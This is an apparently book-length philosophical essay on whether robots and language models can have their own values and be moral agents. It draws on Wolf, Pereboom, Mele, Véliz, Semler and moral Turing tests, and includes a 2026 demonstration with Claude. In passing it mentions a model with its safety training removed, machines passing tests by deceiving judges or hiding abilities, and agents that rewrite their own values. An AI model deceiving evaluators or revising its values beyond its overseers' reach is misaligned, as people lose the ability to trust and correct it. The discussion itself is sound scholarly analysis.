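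Hew also treats the two cases differently. With the robot, we separated the estimates that change from the program that changes them, and then traced the program to a programmer. We could make a similar distinction for the woman. Her opinions change, but she didn't choose the basic ways her brain learns from pleasure, imitation and argument, and she can do little to change them. Or we could treat the robot as a single thing, as we did the woman. Its estimates on Monday affected which actions it tried, and those actions affected the scores it received, so the robot helped supply the rules it followed on Friday. If that contribution is too small to make the robot one of its own suppliers, we need to know how much more the woman contributes.

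Another possible answer, which Hew doesn't give, is to separate the woman from her learning brain and then point out that the chain leads back to evolution, which is not an external human. Her parents passed on their genes, but neither they nor anyone before them designed those genes or decided what her brain should learn to value.

This is a better answer because the robot's makers wanted something from it, whereas natural selection doesn't want anything. If values can be borrowed only from someone who has them, the woman can't have borrowed hers from evolution.

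But it isn't clear that this difference bears on whether values are one's own. Suppose a clinic chooses every gene in an embryo in the hope of producing a generous person. She has an ordinary childhood and grows up to be generous. The causal chain through her brain leads back to the clinic's staff, but few people would tell those she has helped to thank the clinic instead. The lookup table that came together by accident has no values, even though its causal chains don't lead back to any human.

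Having a human designer therefore doesn't seem to prevent someone from having her own values, and the lack of a designer isn't enough to give her values of her own. A defender of the playback argument could insist that the generous woman isn't a moral agent, or that being designed by humans disqualifies machines but not people. The first claim is very hard to believe. The second is roughly what the argument was meant to establish, so the defender can't use it as a premise.

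### An android with an operator

Susan Wolf's perfect android, whose programmer controls even what it "thinks", is a clearer case of borrowed values. Suppose it works at the pool, where it accepts the lifeguard's point about elderly swimmers and rejects the manager's instruction about unpaid bills. Its behaviour would look responsive to feedback, but all the judgement behind it would be the programmer's.

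Wolf asks how we should feel towards such a thing. Gratitude and resentment are examples of what philosophers call reactive attitudes, which we take towards one another. The alternative is the objective attitude, which a mechanic takes towards a car. He may be annoyed that the car won't start, but punishing it would be absurd. Wolf concludes that only the objective attitude towards the android fits the facts, because it is "only a vehicle for carrying out the plans" of its programmer.

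*Wolf's Argument and the Problem of Original Agency* objects that Wolf has described a remotely operated vehicle, like the ones people use to explore the ocean floor, and that its programmer is really an operator. It would then make sense for the parents to be grateful when the android saved their child, but they would be grateful to the operator. This seems correct, but it doesn't make the android an agent, since the only agent in the story is the operator.

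Most robots' makers aren't at the controls, so *Wolf's Argument* also describes how Ted, a paranoid survivalist, protects himself while he sleeps. He first sets up a gun with string and pulleys, so that it fires when anyone opens the door of his shack. Later he builds an armed robot called R2D3, which compares people's faces with a list of friends and adds anyone to whom Ted speaks normally at the door. It learns to spare the postman, but kills his replacement when the postman falls ill. Ted belongs in a secure psychiatric hospital, but nobody would think of sending R2D3 there, any more than they would send the string.

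*Wolf's Argument* concludes that anything designed and programmed has only *derived* agency, so no machine can be an agent in its own right. On this view, a machine trained by reward and punishment derives its agency from the people who reward and punish it. If the machine surprises its designer by behaving sensibly, the designer deserves more praise, but the machine still deserves none.

This verdict about R2D3 is right, but it has a simpler explanation. R2D3 can register nothing about a stranger except that his face isn't on the list. It can't recognise that he is harmless or that killing him would be terrible, and it would be just as unfit for blame if nobody had designed it. To find out whether design itself matters, we need an example of someone who was designed but is as capable as we are.

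### Professor Plum and Ernie

Philosophers who write about free will have been discussing examples like this for decades. In *Living Without Free Will* (2001), Derk Pereboom describes a man called Professor Plum, who murders Ms White for selfish reasons. Plum thinks about what to do, nothing compels him, he endorses the desire he acts on, and he could have responded to different reasons. Pereboom gives four versions of the story, which differ in how Plum came to reason as he does:

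1. Neuroscientists created Plum and control him from moment to moment with something like a radio, directly producing the reasoning that leads to the murder.
2. Neuroscientists created Plum and programmed him at the start to reason selfishly much of the time, but they can't control him any more.
3. Plum is an ordinary human being whose family and community trained him rigorously to reason this way, when he was too young to resist.
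4. Plum is an ordinary human being with an ordinary upbringing, in a world where earlier causes determine everything that happens.

Pereboom expects us to agree that Plum isn't responsible in the first version. He then argues that no two neighbouring versions differ in a way that could make Plum responsible in one but not the other. It follows that Plum isn't responsible in the fourth version, and neither is anyone else whose actions have causes beyond their control.

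The first version closely resembles Wolf's android, and the second resembles a robot whose makers programmed it and no longer intervene. A defender of the playback argument will therefore like these first two versions. But if he accepts all four, he has to conclude that ordinary people in a deterministic world are in the same position as the machines. To avoid that conclusion, he has to find a relevant difference somewhere between the second version and the fourth.

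Mele's zygote argument, from *Free Will and Luck* (2006), makes this more difficult, because nobody interferes with the agent once his life has begun. Diana is a goddess who knows everything about the present state of a deterministic universe and its laws. She wants a certain event to happen in thirty years, so she assembles a zygote, atom by atom, and places it in a woman. The zygote grows into Ernie, a rational and self-controlled man who one day considers his options and decides to do what will bring about the event. If Diana's planning means that Ernie isn't responsible for this, we have to explain why he would have been responsible if the same zygote had formed in the usual way.

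Suppose Ernie becomes a lifeguard, and Diana wanted him to save a particular child. He sees the child drowning and dives in for that reason. The parents might owe Diana some thanks if they knew about her, but it seems harsh to say they owe Ernie none. Perhaps we more readily excuse Plum because he commits a murder and we are looking for someone worse to blame.

There are three main ways to respond to these arguments, and none gives the defender quite what he needs:

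- Some philosophers say that a designed agent like Ernie can be responsible after all. In that case, engineers' having designed a robot doesn't show that it isn't.
- Others look for something wrong with the agent's history, such as manipulation that bypassed the agent's ability to evaluate new values. This restricts how engineers may give a robot its values, but it needn't rule out design altogether.
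- Pereboom accepts that none of these agents is responsible in the sense that makes people deserve praise or blame. The playback argument's conclusion would then be true of machines, but it would be equally true of lifeguards in a deterministic world.

### Upbringing as an outside source

Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, thinks the relevant difference is design. Suppose X secretly arranges things so that Y can only do what harms Z, but leaves Y to decide how. Y may still be responsible, because harming Z may be what Y really wants. If X instead changes Y's mind so that Y can't think of doing anything but harming Z, Y isn't responsible. Courtenage thinks a machine is always in this second position, because its design determines what it wants as well as what it can do.

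On this view, making some choices at random doesn't make a machine's values its own, because its designers decided that it should choose that way. Being able to rewrite itself doesn't either, because it would have to judge each change by the standards it already had, which came from the original design or from earlier changes judged the same way.

But people also begin with values they didn't choose. Hakli and Mäkelä describe a soldier's son who takes on the values of his tyrannical father and becomes a mercenary. After a couple of years he grows uncomfortable, has a serious crisis, abandons nearly everything he believed in and becomes a peace activist. Hakli and Mäkelä ask whether we can even imagine this story about a robot. That is a fair challenge to anyone who thinks today's robots are like us, but the son doesn't escape everything he was given. His discomfort came perhaps from a natural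 sympathy he didn't choose, or from his experiences in the war. He then judged his father's values by whatever other standards he had. If that is enough to make his new values his own, a robot's values can't be ruled out just because it also has to judge them by standards it already has.

Beth, in Mele's example, is also less like the robot than she first appears. Brainwashing her was terrible because it replaced, without her consent, values she already had. When the makers first switched on the pool robot, it had no earlier values to replace. In this respect it was more like a baby than like Beth. The comparison with Beth would be much closer if the robot had worked at the pool for years, developed its own view of whom to help, and then received an overnight update that made it care about wristbands. So if Beth's history is objectionable because someone overrode her values, the objection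 applies to certain ways of *changing* a robot, not to building one.

The most important difference between design and upbringing is probably that designers have more control than parents. The parents of a soldier or a lifeguard can't know what he will think in thirty years. A company can build a thousand versions of a robot, test each on ten thousand simulated rescues, and sell as many copies as it wants of the version it likes best. But this is a difference of degree. Courtenage accepts that a sufficiently "weak" design might leave a machine free enough to be responsible, just as other people can influence us through education without depriving us of responsibility. For example, a robot might have only the general goal of making people happy by being happy itself, and have to learn how from the happy people it met. Courtenage doesn't say how weak the design would have to be.

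Limited control by the designers wouldn't be enough to make a robot's values its own. If careless makers built a robot that ended up caring about red swimming costumes, they would have had little control over what it valued, but its interest in red costumes would be no more its own than a carefully designed concern for children. Ownership might depend on whether the robot can do something about a value once it has it.

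### Executors and free agents

This is close to Hunyadi's distinction between a moral agent and an executor of principles, which depends on the process that leads to a decision. Suppose two pool robots both rescue children whose parents haven't paid. The first does so because a programmer told it to ignore payment. The second used to check for payment, but stopped when it worked out that payment had nothing to do with why children need rescuing. The first is plainly an executor. The second at least has the right general kind of process, though Hunyadi might still call it an executor if its makers had programmed in the principles it used to work this out.

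One proposal for building something like the second robot calls it a "free agent". It needn't be free to do whatever it likes, and it could be a chatbot that can only answer yes or no. It is supposed to be free in what it can come to think. The design has three main parts:

- A *world model* records the states the agent can be in and which actions lead from one to another.
- An *evaluation* gives each state a number, and the agent tends to move towards states with higher numbers. The designer chooses the first set of numbers.
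- *Mental actions* let the agent store, compare and change information in a private workspace. The agent learns to use them because they help it to plan, but from time to time it also uses them to revise the evaluation itself.

Ordinary machine learning systems can change their behaviour to earn a higher score. A free agent could also change what counts as a higher score. The hope is that such an agent would become moral roughly as people do, by noticing that it could act differently and asking whether anything is more worth doing than anything else.

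Suppose the makers set the robot's value for a paying child's safety at 10 and for a non-paying child's safety at 0. The robot finds that the children are alike in every way that has to do with drowning. It has learned from its other work to treat like cases alike, so it has to change one of the numbers. It could raise the 0 to 10 and rescue everyone, but lowering the 10 to 0 and rescuing nobody would be just as consistent. If it raises the 0, it must already give some weight to children's safety, and we again have to ask where that weight came from.

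So an agent's starting point may matter a great deal, however well it reasons. One objection to the proposal is that an artificial agent might lack much of what human beings have in common. If you patiently explain kindness to a psychopath, he may understand it very well and use that understanding to manipulate kind people. The proposal's answer, which is reasonable, is to try many different starting points and environments and see how far the results converge. If agents with very different first evaluations all came to care about drowning children, it would be hard to say that each was only carrying out its designer's values, although they might all have learned from the same books.

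Another objection is that the whole process, revisions included, is just a more complicated fixed procedure. We could describe a free agent that way, but someone who knew enough about your brain might be able to describe you that way too. If your values could still be your own under that description, so could a free agent's.

### Asking Claude what matters

A follow-up to this proposal, from 2026, applies the idea to language models. It has four steps:

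1. Start with a language model that has had no training in how to behave. Ideally, the text it learned from would contain no moral philosophy or politics.
2. Train it to solve problems by reasoning, but don't include any ethical dilemmas.
3. Ask it to reason about whether anything matters, and to suggest a change to itself that would make it act on its reasoning.
4. If the suggestion is sensible, make the change. Then repeat the process until further changes make little difference.

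This demonstration tested only the third step, using Claude Sonnet 4.6, which Anthropic had already trained to behave in certain ways. A user told it to take on the persona of a rational and unbiased observer of the universe and make the best case it could for each of two views, that some things matter more than others and that good and bad are human inventions or some kind of error. Claude then had to compare the two views, reach a conclusion about how to act, and write a text that people could paste before a question so that a language model would answer in line with that conclusion.

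For the first view, Claude argued that pain is bad because of how it feels, not just because we try to avoid it. For the second, it argued that evolution would have given us our moral beliefs whether or not they were true. It concluded that suffering really is bad and flourishing really is good for conscious beings, but urged caution about more specific moral claims. It also acknowledged a gap in its argument, since something can be bad for the person who suffers it without automatically giving anyone else a reason to prevent it. In the text it wrote for other models, Claude told them to reason carefully about what matters and warned them against merely performing ethics. When the user asked whether there was a better way to achieve this, Claude suggested several, including changes to the principles Anthropic uses in training.

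This is a thoughtful answer, and it would be unfair to compare it with a video, since nobody recorded it in advance. But it doesn't show that Claude has values of its own. One reason is that the main arguments on both sides are well known to philosophers and very probably appear many times in the human writing that models are trained on. We would expect much the same answer from a model that had worked out what it cared about and from one that was good at writing philosophy essays. The first step of the procedure might have helped to tell the two apart, but Claude hadn't been through it.

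The user also supplied more of the answer than it may seem. The prompt told Claude to keep asking whether it was wrong, and to reflect on the entire reasoning process as well as the conclusion. Claude was therefore following instructions, as a good executor would, when it stressed its own fallibility and recommended a way of reasoning instead of a fixed list of conclusions. These two features are supposed to be the most promising part of the result.

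Another argument for independent values is that other models give similar answers about suffering, including some whose safety training people have tried to remove. For example, an "uncensored" version of Claude Opus 4.7 gave a similar answer to the same prompt. This is some evidence that models have other reasons for describing suffering as bad than that their makers trained them to be nice. However, all these models learned from large amounts of human writing, in which people usually present suffering as bad, so their agreement doesn't show whether they reached this view by reasoning or picked it up from us.

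Finally, a value has to guide what an agent does, even in the least demanding of the three senses. Claude wrote an essay and some instructions. Nothing in the conversation required it to choose between preventing suffering and something else it had been trained to do, and if the user had opened a new conversation without pasting in the instructions, Claude's conclusion would have had no effect there. We would need systematic tests to learn whether Claude reaches the same view when someone words the question differently or argues for the opposite, and whether the view affects its choices. The follow-up itself acknowledges that a model might switch between the two views depending on how the user phrased the prompt.

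None of this shows that Claude *lacks* values of its own. Running the whole procedure would be more informative, but even the first step would leave in the novels, letters and news reports in which people treat suffering as terrible. If the engineers removed those too, the model might have too little information about people to interpret what the user was asking.

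## Does a moral agent have to be able to feel?

When Claude compared the two views about value, it argued that pain is bad because of how it feels. If so, a machine that has never felt anything might be missing the main reason for rescuing a child, however well it carries out the rescue. Even if the pool robot recognises every relevant reason, rejects the manager's instruction about unpaid bills, and has thoroughly revised its starting values, many philosophers would still say that it only mimics morality, because it has no experiences.

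In *Artificial Moral Agency*, Gudmunsen (2023) quotes Behdadi and Munthe on the two main arguments that a moral agent must be conscious. One is that a being needs consciousness to make the kinds of decisions and judgements moral agents make. The other is that praise and blame are meaningful only if their target is conscious.

### Moral zombies

In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary creature that matches a human being molecule for molecule and behaves in the same way, but has no experiences. It complains about the cold without feeling cold. Philosophers use zombies to argue that consciousness is something over and above the physical body, but Véliz uses them to ask a question about ethics. Her "moral zombie" gives to charity, protects vulnerable people and sometimes betrays its friends, but it feels no joy at saving a life and no guilt about taking one. It could obviously do good and harm.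 Her question is whether it could be a moral agent, and her argument that it couldn't also covers algorithms:

1. A moral agent must be autonomous, and must be accountable for what it does.
2. Only a sentient being, one that can feel pleasure and pain, can be either.
3. Algorithms are not sentient.
4. So algorithms are not moral agents.

Véliz considers eight meanings of "autonomy" and rejects most of them as tests of moral agency. Functioning without help can't be enough, because a tornado does that. Being true to oneself isn't necessary, because someone who ignores her deepest convictions and copies other people is still a moral agent. That leaves governing oneself and responding to reasons. Suppose someone asks a zombie, which behaves like a person but feels nothing, to stop standing on her foot because it hurts, and the zombie steps back. Véliz doubts that it is responding to her reason,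 because it has never felt pain. She also doubts that its goals are its own, because it can't feel that it approves of them.

Being accountable means being answerable to other people, who may blame us if we ignore their claims. Véliz thinks we can't guide our actions by those claims without some sense of what it is like to be harmed. We needn't have had the same experience, since a woman who has never given birth can sympathise with someone in labour, but only if she has some acquaintance with pain. When we think about injuring someone, we remember what pain feels like and flinch. For a machine that feels nothing, Véliz says, values are at most "items on a list", perhaps each with a numerical weight.

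The third premise is about actual machines. Véliz admits she can't prove that algorithms feel nothing, but adds that she can't prove it about rocks either. She thinks anyone who believes algorithms are sentient has to give evidence for it.

### How a zombie differs from a recording

Neither a recording nor a zombie feels anything, but a zombie responds to everything that a person would respond to, while a recording responds to nothing. If the child sinks a metre further to the left, a zombie lifeguard goes left. If someone gives him a good argument for watching elderly swimmers, he watches them.

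The two cases therefore support different premises of the playback argument. The recording supports premise 3, that a moral agent must have values of its own. It gives little support to premise 2, that a machine is like the player in the relevant respect, because a responsive robot is so unlike a film.

The zombie example is meant to support premise 2. If a creature that responds exactly as we do can still have no values, then the pool robot may have none either, however well it handles feedback. But a zombie needn't have a maker. Like the lookup table that formed by accident, it could therefore show only that values are absent, not that they belong to someone else.

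The two comparisons also require different evidence to answer. Showing that the pool robot responds to reasons answers only the comparison with a recording, while showing that it can feel would answer only the comparison with a zombie. Suppose the replay robot felt horror whenever its gripper closed on water, but still repeated the same movements. It would be a moral patient, since we might have a duty to switch it off for its own sake, but it would be no closer to being a moral agent.

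The recording is the less controversial example, because everybody agrees that a film has no values. Whether a zombie has values depends on whether valuing something requires feeling, which is the point in dispute. Gudmunsen similarly argues that people who find it obvious that zombies can't be moral agents already assume that moral agency requires consciousness.

### What if the machine learns from criticism?

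A functionalist might reply to Véliz that being a moral agent is just acting like one. On this view, a machine qualifies if it seems to respond to moral reasons, avoids harm, and changes its behaviour after criticism and punishment. Many people have stopped worrying about whether a digital assistant really understands them (the question behind the Chinese room), so perhaps they should also stop worrying about whether it is really moral.

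Véliz first replies that we may never build a machine that behaves as well as a moral agent. Programmers can only give it stand-ins for moral reasons. For example, they might tell it not to make people cry, as a stand-in for not making them suffer. But vaccinating a child may be right even though the child cries. They could add an exception for vaccinations, but the machine would go wrong again in the next situation they hadn't thought of.

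This is a serious practical worry, but it can't show that a moral zombie isn't an agent, because the zombie by definition behaves as well as we do. People also rely on indirect signs. A lifeguard, for example, has to infer a child's fear from the child's face and movements.

Véliz is more worried that treating algorithms as moral agents would excuse the people who design and use them, and so encourage recklessness. That may be a good reason not to *call* machines moral agents, but it doesn't show that none of them is one. It also isn't clear that blaming the machine would excuse its makers. We can blame both a lifeguard who ignores a drowning child and the employer who never trained him.

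Véliz's reply about punishment is better. She thinks locking a robot in a cell would not punish it, because only a being that values freedom can suffer from losing it. When the pool robot loses a point, it adjusts an estimate and its behaviour then improves, but this doesn't show that it regrets anything.

However, criticism can work without hurting anybody. The lifeguard who points out that elderly swimmers drown too is offering the robot a reason, and the robot doesn't have to feel ashamed to see that he is right. Véliz can resist this example only by returning to her claim that an unfeeling machine can't respond to a reason *as* a reason.

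### Semler's machine without consciousness

Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, rejects that claim. She imagines engineers who want to build a robot that is a moral agent and who can give it any ability except consciousness. She argues that they could still succeed.

Semler is writing about *phenomenal* consciousness, the felt side of experience. She distinguishes it from access consciousness, which means having information available for memory, reasoning and so on. She agrees that a moral agent needs access consciousness, which zombies have.

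She discusses four capacities that an agent needs in order to act for moral reasons and be responsible for what it does:

- *Action.* An agent needs beliefs, desires and intentions. Someone who takes her passport to Zurich believes that Switzerland is a country, but there needn't be any feeling of believing it. On a popular account, a desire is a state that combines with beliefs to produce action, so it needn't involve a feeling either.
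- *Moral concepts.* Toddlers can act, but they don't yet have concepts like moral wrongness. A machine that had never felt pain would lack part of the concept of pain. But it could know that people in pain want it to stop, that pain affects how they behave, and that causing it is bad. Semler thinks this is enough for it to work out its obligations.
- *Responsiveness to moral reasons.* Suppose the quickest way home would injure a bystander. A moral agent has to notice the danger to the bystander, count it as a reason against going that way, and be able to take the longer route because of it. Feelings often help people to notice such things, but they can also learn about them from a description.
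- *Moral understanding.* An agent needs some grasp of why actions are right or wrong. Semler borrows a list of abilities from the philosopher Alison Hills, which includes following someone else's explanation, giving one in your own words, and drawing the right conclusion about a similar case. These are all abilities to reason.

The case for the third capacity is fairly convincing. Most people would agree that a lifeguard can respond to a reason even if he learned of the danger from a report and felt nothing while reading it.

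The first is less secure, because all of Semler's examples of unfelt beliefs and desires come from people who also have feelings. In one, a woman wants a marker so that she can write on a whiteboard. She wants to write to share what she knows, and perhaps in the end because sharing it will be fulfilling. Semler replies that it isn't clear that this chain of desires has to end in a feeling, or that the feeling would be part of the desire. That may be right, but the example doesn't show what desires would be like in a being that never found anything fulfilling.

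### Do you need to know what pain is like?

One objection to Semler's fourth capacity is that moral understanding requires empathy. Philosophers often discuss psychopaths here, because many psychopaths are good at working out what others feel but don't share those feelings. Véliz thinks that psychopaths can report what other people consider wrong without having moral convictions themselves. She also cites evidence that psychopaths who tolerate more pain tend to be more callous.

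Semler suggests two other explanations: psychopaths may be moral agents who understand morality and behave badly anyway, or they may fall short of moral agency because they are bad at governing themselves rationally, not because they lack empathy. If either is possible, psychopaths don't show that a moral agent must share other people's feelings. They also don't show that sentience is enough for moral agency, since they can feel pleasure and pain. Véliz accepts this and claims only that sentience is necessary.

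Semler also argues that our own experiences contribute less to moral understanding than we might think. Having been sad isn't enough to know what depression is like, and a person with depression might reasonably object to someone who claimed it was. We can understand why it is wrong to make an octopus suffer even though we have no idea what it is like to be one.

But the people in these examples have all suffered in some way, so they might be extending a small amount of experience to unfamiliar cases, which is all that Véliz requires. Semler admits that no known being has moral understanding without any consciousness, so her claim that one could exist is partly speculative. She replies by asking what the small amount of experience is supposed to add. If a zombie harmed someone, knew that it was wrong, explained why, and offered to compensate the victim, it would lack only the knowledge of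 what being harmed feels like. She doesn't see why this gap should stop us from holding it responsible.

Perhaps the best answer is that a being that has never felt anything bad could learn a great deal about what people do when they are in pain, but would have to take our word that pain is bad and that any of this matters. This would make the zombie more like the video playback, since its concern for a drowning child would depend on what others had told it about suffering.

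It isn't clear how much this proves, though. A lifeguard who has never come close to drowning also has to take other people's word for how terrible it is, and we don't conclude that his concern belongs to them. Véliz would need to explain why the lifeguard can make that knowledge his own while the zombie can't.

Véliz could appeal to motivation, since she follows Hume in holding that beliefs alone don't move us to act morally and that we also need passions. Semler replies that we don't do everything for the sake of our own feelings. Kantians think we can do something simply because it is right, and an unfeeling agent could still want other people to be well off.

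This reply is a bit hasty. Véliz can accept that a lifeguard rescues a child for the child's sake rather than to feel good, and add that without any feelings he could act only for the sake of his own programming. But the question is still whether an unfeeling being can have a real desire for someone else's good, and Hume's claim doesn't settle this if a desire needn't be a feeling.

### Praise without pride

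*Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency* links moral agency to accountability and holds that it is rational to praise or blame only beings that can experience states like pride and shame. On this view, thanking the pool robot would be as pointless as thanking the life ring.

Semler agrees that some kinds of praise would be out of place for an unfeeling agent, such as praise meant to make it happy. But she thinks such an agent could still be praiseworthy, because it could help a stranger for the reason that makes helping right. This distinction seems correct. We praise lifeguards who died attempting a rescue, and we don't think they deserve the praise any less because they can't enjoy it.

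Blame is harder to separate from feeling, because part of its point may be to make the wrongdoer feel guilty. But we also blame people to get them to admit what they did, compensate the victim and behave differently, and a zombie could do all three. Semler accepts that her argument won't convince philosophers who think emotions are central to responsibility.

In *Blameworthiness, Control, and Consciousness*, Hatcher argues for a consciousness requirement in a different way, claiming that people are blameworthy only for what they do in response to a reason they are conscious of. His opening example is Ken Parks, a Canadian who drove to his mother-in-law's house one night in 1987 and killed her, apparently while sleepwalking. It is natural to think that Parks wasn't to blame because he wasn't conscious of what he was doing.

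But besides lacking feelings, a sleepwalker can't use what he knows about the person in front of him to decide what to do. A zombie can use what it knows in this way, so the case of Parks gives us no reason to excuse it. If being conscious of a reason means only that the reason is available for deliberation, a zombie could satisfy Hatcher's requirement.

Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller (2021), in *First-person representations and responsible agency in AI*, similarly argue that the usual requirements of control and knowledge don't rule out responsible machines in principle. They find it more difficult to see how a machine could be aware of its own actions, which they think requires representing those actions in a first-person way. The robot would have to represent the rescue as something *it* is doing. Semler notes that this view leaves open whether such a representation requires any feeling.

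### If we can't tell who is conscious

Gudmunsen's objection to a consciousness requirement is that we couldn't apply it. The argument, called the Epistemic Challenge, has three premises:

1. We don't know whether other agents are conscious.
2. If we don't know this, then our judgements about who is a moral agent can't depend on who is conscious.
3. If those judgements can't depend on who is conscious, then consciousness can't be a condition of moral agency.

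Gudmunsen thinks the first premise is false as it stands, because we have plenty of evidence that other people are conscious. They are built and behave like us, and it would be strange if only one of us had experiences. So Gudmunsen restricts the argument to non-humans and concludes that they don't have to be conscious to be moral agents.

People sometimes feel confident that a non-human is a moral agent. Viewers of *Star Trek* take it for granted that Worf, an alien, is one, whereas the show spent a whole episode discussing the status of Data, an android. Gudmunsen thinks this is because Worf is played by a human actor with some additions to his face. Experts also disagree about real cases. *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"* discusses Seth's view that the kinds of machines we now build are poor candidates for consciousness, although machines that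 were in some sense alive might be better ones. The post's writer had previously thought the general approach behind this view poorly motivated.

There may be no fact about whether a robot is conscious. Some philosophers think that "conscious" could refer equally well to a kind of brain activity or to a kind of functional organisation. Humans have both, but an octopus or a robot might have only the second. If nothing settles which one the word refers to, then "Is the robot conscious?" has no definite answer, and if moral agency requires consciousness, "Is the robot a moral agent?" would have no definite answer either.

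The obvious reply to the third premise is that something can matter even if we can't detect it. Suppose a lifeguard stays in his chair while a child drowns, and nobody will ever know whether he had fainted or was ignoring her. Whether he is to blame still depends on which of these happened.

Gudmunsen answers this kind of reply with an imaginary planet where half of the watery liquid is H₂O, half is a different substance, and nobody can ever tell them apart. The inhabitants call both "water", and Gudmunsen argues that they are right to, because their word can't refer to a difference that nobody could detect. In the same way, "moral agent" couldn't refer only to conscious beings if we could never detect anyone else's consciousness.

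But under the restricted argument, we can still know that other people are conscious. So our concept of a moral agent could include consciousness because of what we know about people, leaving us unsure whether it applies to a robot. Gudmunsen thinks this would be unfairly centred on humans, and compares it to keeping Newton's physics because it works for large objects, even though it can't explain very small ones. The comparison isn't quite right, because Newton's physics makes false predictions about small particles, whereas a consciousness requirement makes no prediction about the pool robot until we know whether it is conscious.

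The Epistemic Challenge shows that anyone who says the robot isn't a moral agent because it can't feel should be no more confident of this than of their theory about which things can feel. It doesn't refute the requirement that moral agents be able to feel.

### A lifeguard who feels nothing

Kant describes a man whose own sorrows have destroyed his sympathy for others, but who still helps people because he thinks it is his duty. Kant thinks the man's help then has genuine moral worth. Suppose a lifeguard is permanently like this. When a child goes under, he feels no alarm or pity, but he dives in because he believes her life matters more than his comfort. He feels no pride afterwards, and he would have felt no guilt if he had stayed in his chair.

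The parents should surely thank him, and they could have blamed him if he had ignored their daughter. That is hard to explain if praise and blame make sense only for beings that can feel pride and shame.

Véliz can count him as a moral agent, because he can still feel a burn or a toothache. But she also thinks that moral emotions, such as compassion and guilt, may be necessary. If they are, she has to deny that he is a moral agent, which seems harsh. If they aren't, she needs to explain how his capacity to feel pain bears on the rescue. She could say that feeling pain helps him understand suffering, even though it doesn't move him to act. As a follower of Hume, she might add that his sense of duty is itself a passion too calm for him to notice.

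Semler's account handles him more easily, since he has the right beliefs, wants the child to live, and acts accordingly. But he is conscious, so his case doesn't prove that she is right about zombies. Suppose that he gradually lost his remaining experiences, including pain, taste and the look of the water, while his behaviour stayed the same. Semler would say that he was a moral agent throughout. Véliz would have to say that he stopped being one at some point, although neither his colleagues nor the children he rescued could tell when. The Epistemic Challenge is strongest here. But once he had lost all experience, many people would be reluctant to say that he still *cared* about the children, even if they couldn't identify anything he had stopped doing.

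The example shows fairly clearly that someone can act morally without feeling anything about it at the time, but not that someone who has never been able to feel anything could do so.

### Agents we couldn't hurt

Semler's view, even if right, does not imply that today's machines are moral agents. In her doctoral thesis, *On Artificial Moral Agency* (2025), she argues that existing AI systems lack the mental states needed for intentional action and have very little of the moral competence that agency requires. In a podcast interview, *Moral Agents with Jen Semler* (Byford and Semler, 2026), she says that the only way she knows to make a moral agent is to have and raise a child, and that humans should keep making moral decisions for now.

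She also thinks artificial moral agents would differ from us in important ways. If only conscious beings are moral patients, as she believes, an unfeeling robot could have duties to us while we had none to it. *Moral Agents Unlike Us (Extended Abstract)* gives this difference in moral status, and differences in feeling, as reasons to require people to make certain decisions even if machines met all the standard conditions for moral agency. For example, we might want a human judge to decide a prison sentence because the judge has some idea of what losing one's freedom is like.

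The main unresolved question is whether wanting something without feeling anything is enough for caring about it. Semler describes desires by what they do, and on that description a zombie can want a child to live. Véliz thinks nothing can matter to a being that feels nothing. Each thinks the other has the burden of proof, and neither has shown that the other's view is incoherent.

If Véliz is right that a machine without feelings lacks values, defenders of the playback argument don't need to compare the machine to a video player. They would instead have to show that it has no feelings. If Semler is right, they would have to show that it lacks at least one of the capacities she describes, and its good behaviour may be poor evidence about several of them.

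## Can tests tell moral mimicry from moral competence in language models?

Most of the evidence about how real machines handle moral questions now comes from language models, and most of that evidence is text the models wrote. Engineers train a language model to predict the next word (or part of a word) in a large amount of text, then usually train it further to give answers people prefer. The text includes many human arguments about honesty, fairness and harm, so a model can learn what people say about them whether or not it weighs them before answering.

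Saying that a language model generates the most plausible continuation of a prompt describes its task but leaves open how the model does it. The most plausible continuation of a long multiplication is the right answer, and one good way to predict it is to multiply. Some people still think the task shows that models only mimic morality. The legal scholar Ignacio Cofone, quoted in IBM Think's *The AI ethics illusion*, gives it as his reason for saying that "what we are seeing is not moral reasoning". Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) are more careful in *Do large language models rank moral values?*. They say that nothing in the training task *requires* a model to weigh values when it answers a moral question, so we have to test whether it does.

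In 2022, Gabriel Simmons used the phrase "moral mimicry" for an early finding of this kind. When he told models of the GPT-3 generation to answer as a liberal or as a conservative, they stressed the moral themes that psychologists associate with each group. Those models are long out of date, and the finding showed only that they could imitate moral outlooks. It didn't show that they could do nothing else, since a novelist can also write convincingly in the voice of someone she disagrees with.

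### The moral Turing test

In 2000, Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser proposed a moral version of the Turing test in *Prolegomena to any future artificial moral agent*. Judges in Turing's test can ask about anything, but in this version the conversation is only about morality. The machine passes if judges can't tell it from a person more often than they would by guessing.

Allen and his colleagues saw that this test rewards skill at talking about morality. A pool robot that couldn't explain itself would fail even if it never let a child drown. So they also suggested a comparative version, in which judges read descriptions of what a person and a machine did, without knowing which is which, and say who behaved less morally. The machine passes if the judges don't pick it more often than the person. This version may be too lenient, because people often behave badly and we might want machines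 to do better.

Linda Johansson defends the test in *The Functional Morality of Robots* (2010). She thinks we should use the same criteria for robots as for people. We decide whether someone is a moral agent by looking at how they behave and listening to their reasons, and we never check separately that they understand those reasons. If a robot does as well by these criteria, Johansson says, we should hold it responsible too.

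This is a fair challenge to anyone who demands that a machine prove something no human has ever proved. But the same behaviour can be better evidence in one case than in another. If a ten-year-old explains clearly why it was wrong to leave a friend out of a game, we are impressed, because she is unlikely to have read a thousand explanations of why that is wrong. A language model probably has read that many, so although its explanation may be just as good as hers, we have less reason to think it came from working the problem out.

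Thomas Arnold and Matthias Scheutz make a more basic objection in *Against the Moral Turing Test* (2016). The test is about imitation, so it measures what a judge believes about the machine. A machine could pass by deceiving the judge, or by reasoning as badly as people do. It might even have to hide that it could do better. Arnold and Scheutz would prefer verification, which means designing systems whose reasoning people can inspect, so that we know in advance how the systems will decide.

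Successful imitation can't establish agency, because a large enough lookup table would pass any imitation test. Verification wouldn't establish agency either, since we could inspect every rule in the pool robot and still disagree about whose values the rules expressed. Verification is also difficult to apply to language models, because nobody wrote down the procedure by which they reach their answers.

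*Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024) illustrates how odd the test is. American adults compared moral evaluations written by people with others written by GPT-4. They rated the model's evaluations higher on nearly every measure, but did better than chance when asked to guess which ones came from a computer. So the model did well on the comparative test and failed the original one, possibly because its answers were too good. Neither result shows how the model produced its evaluations.

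### The facsimile problem

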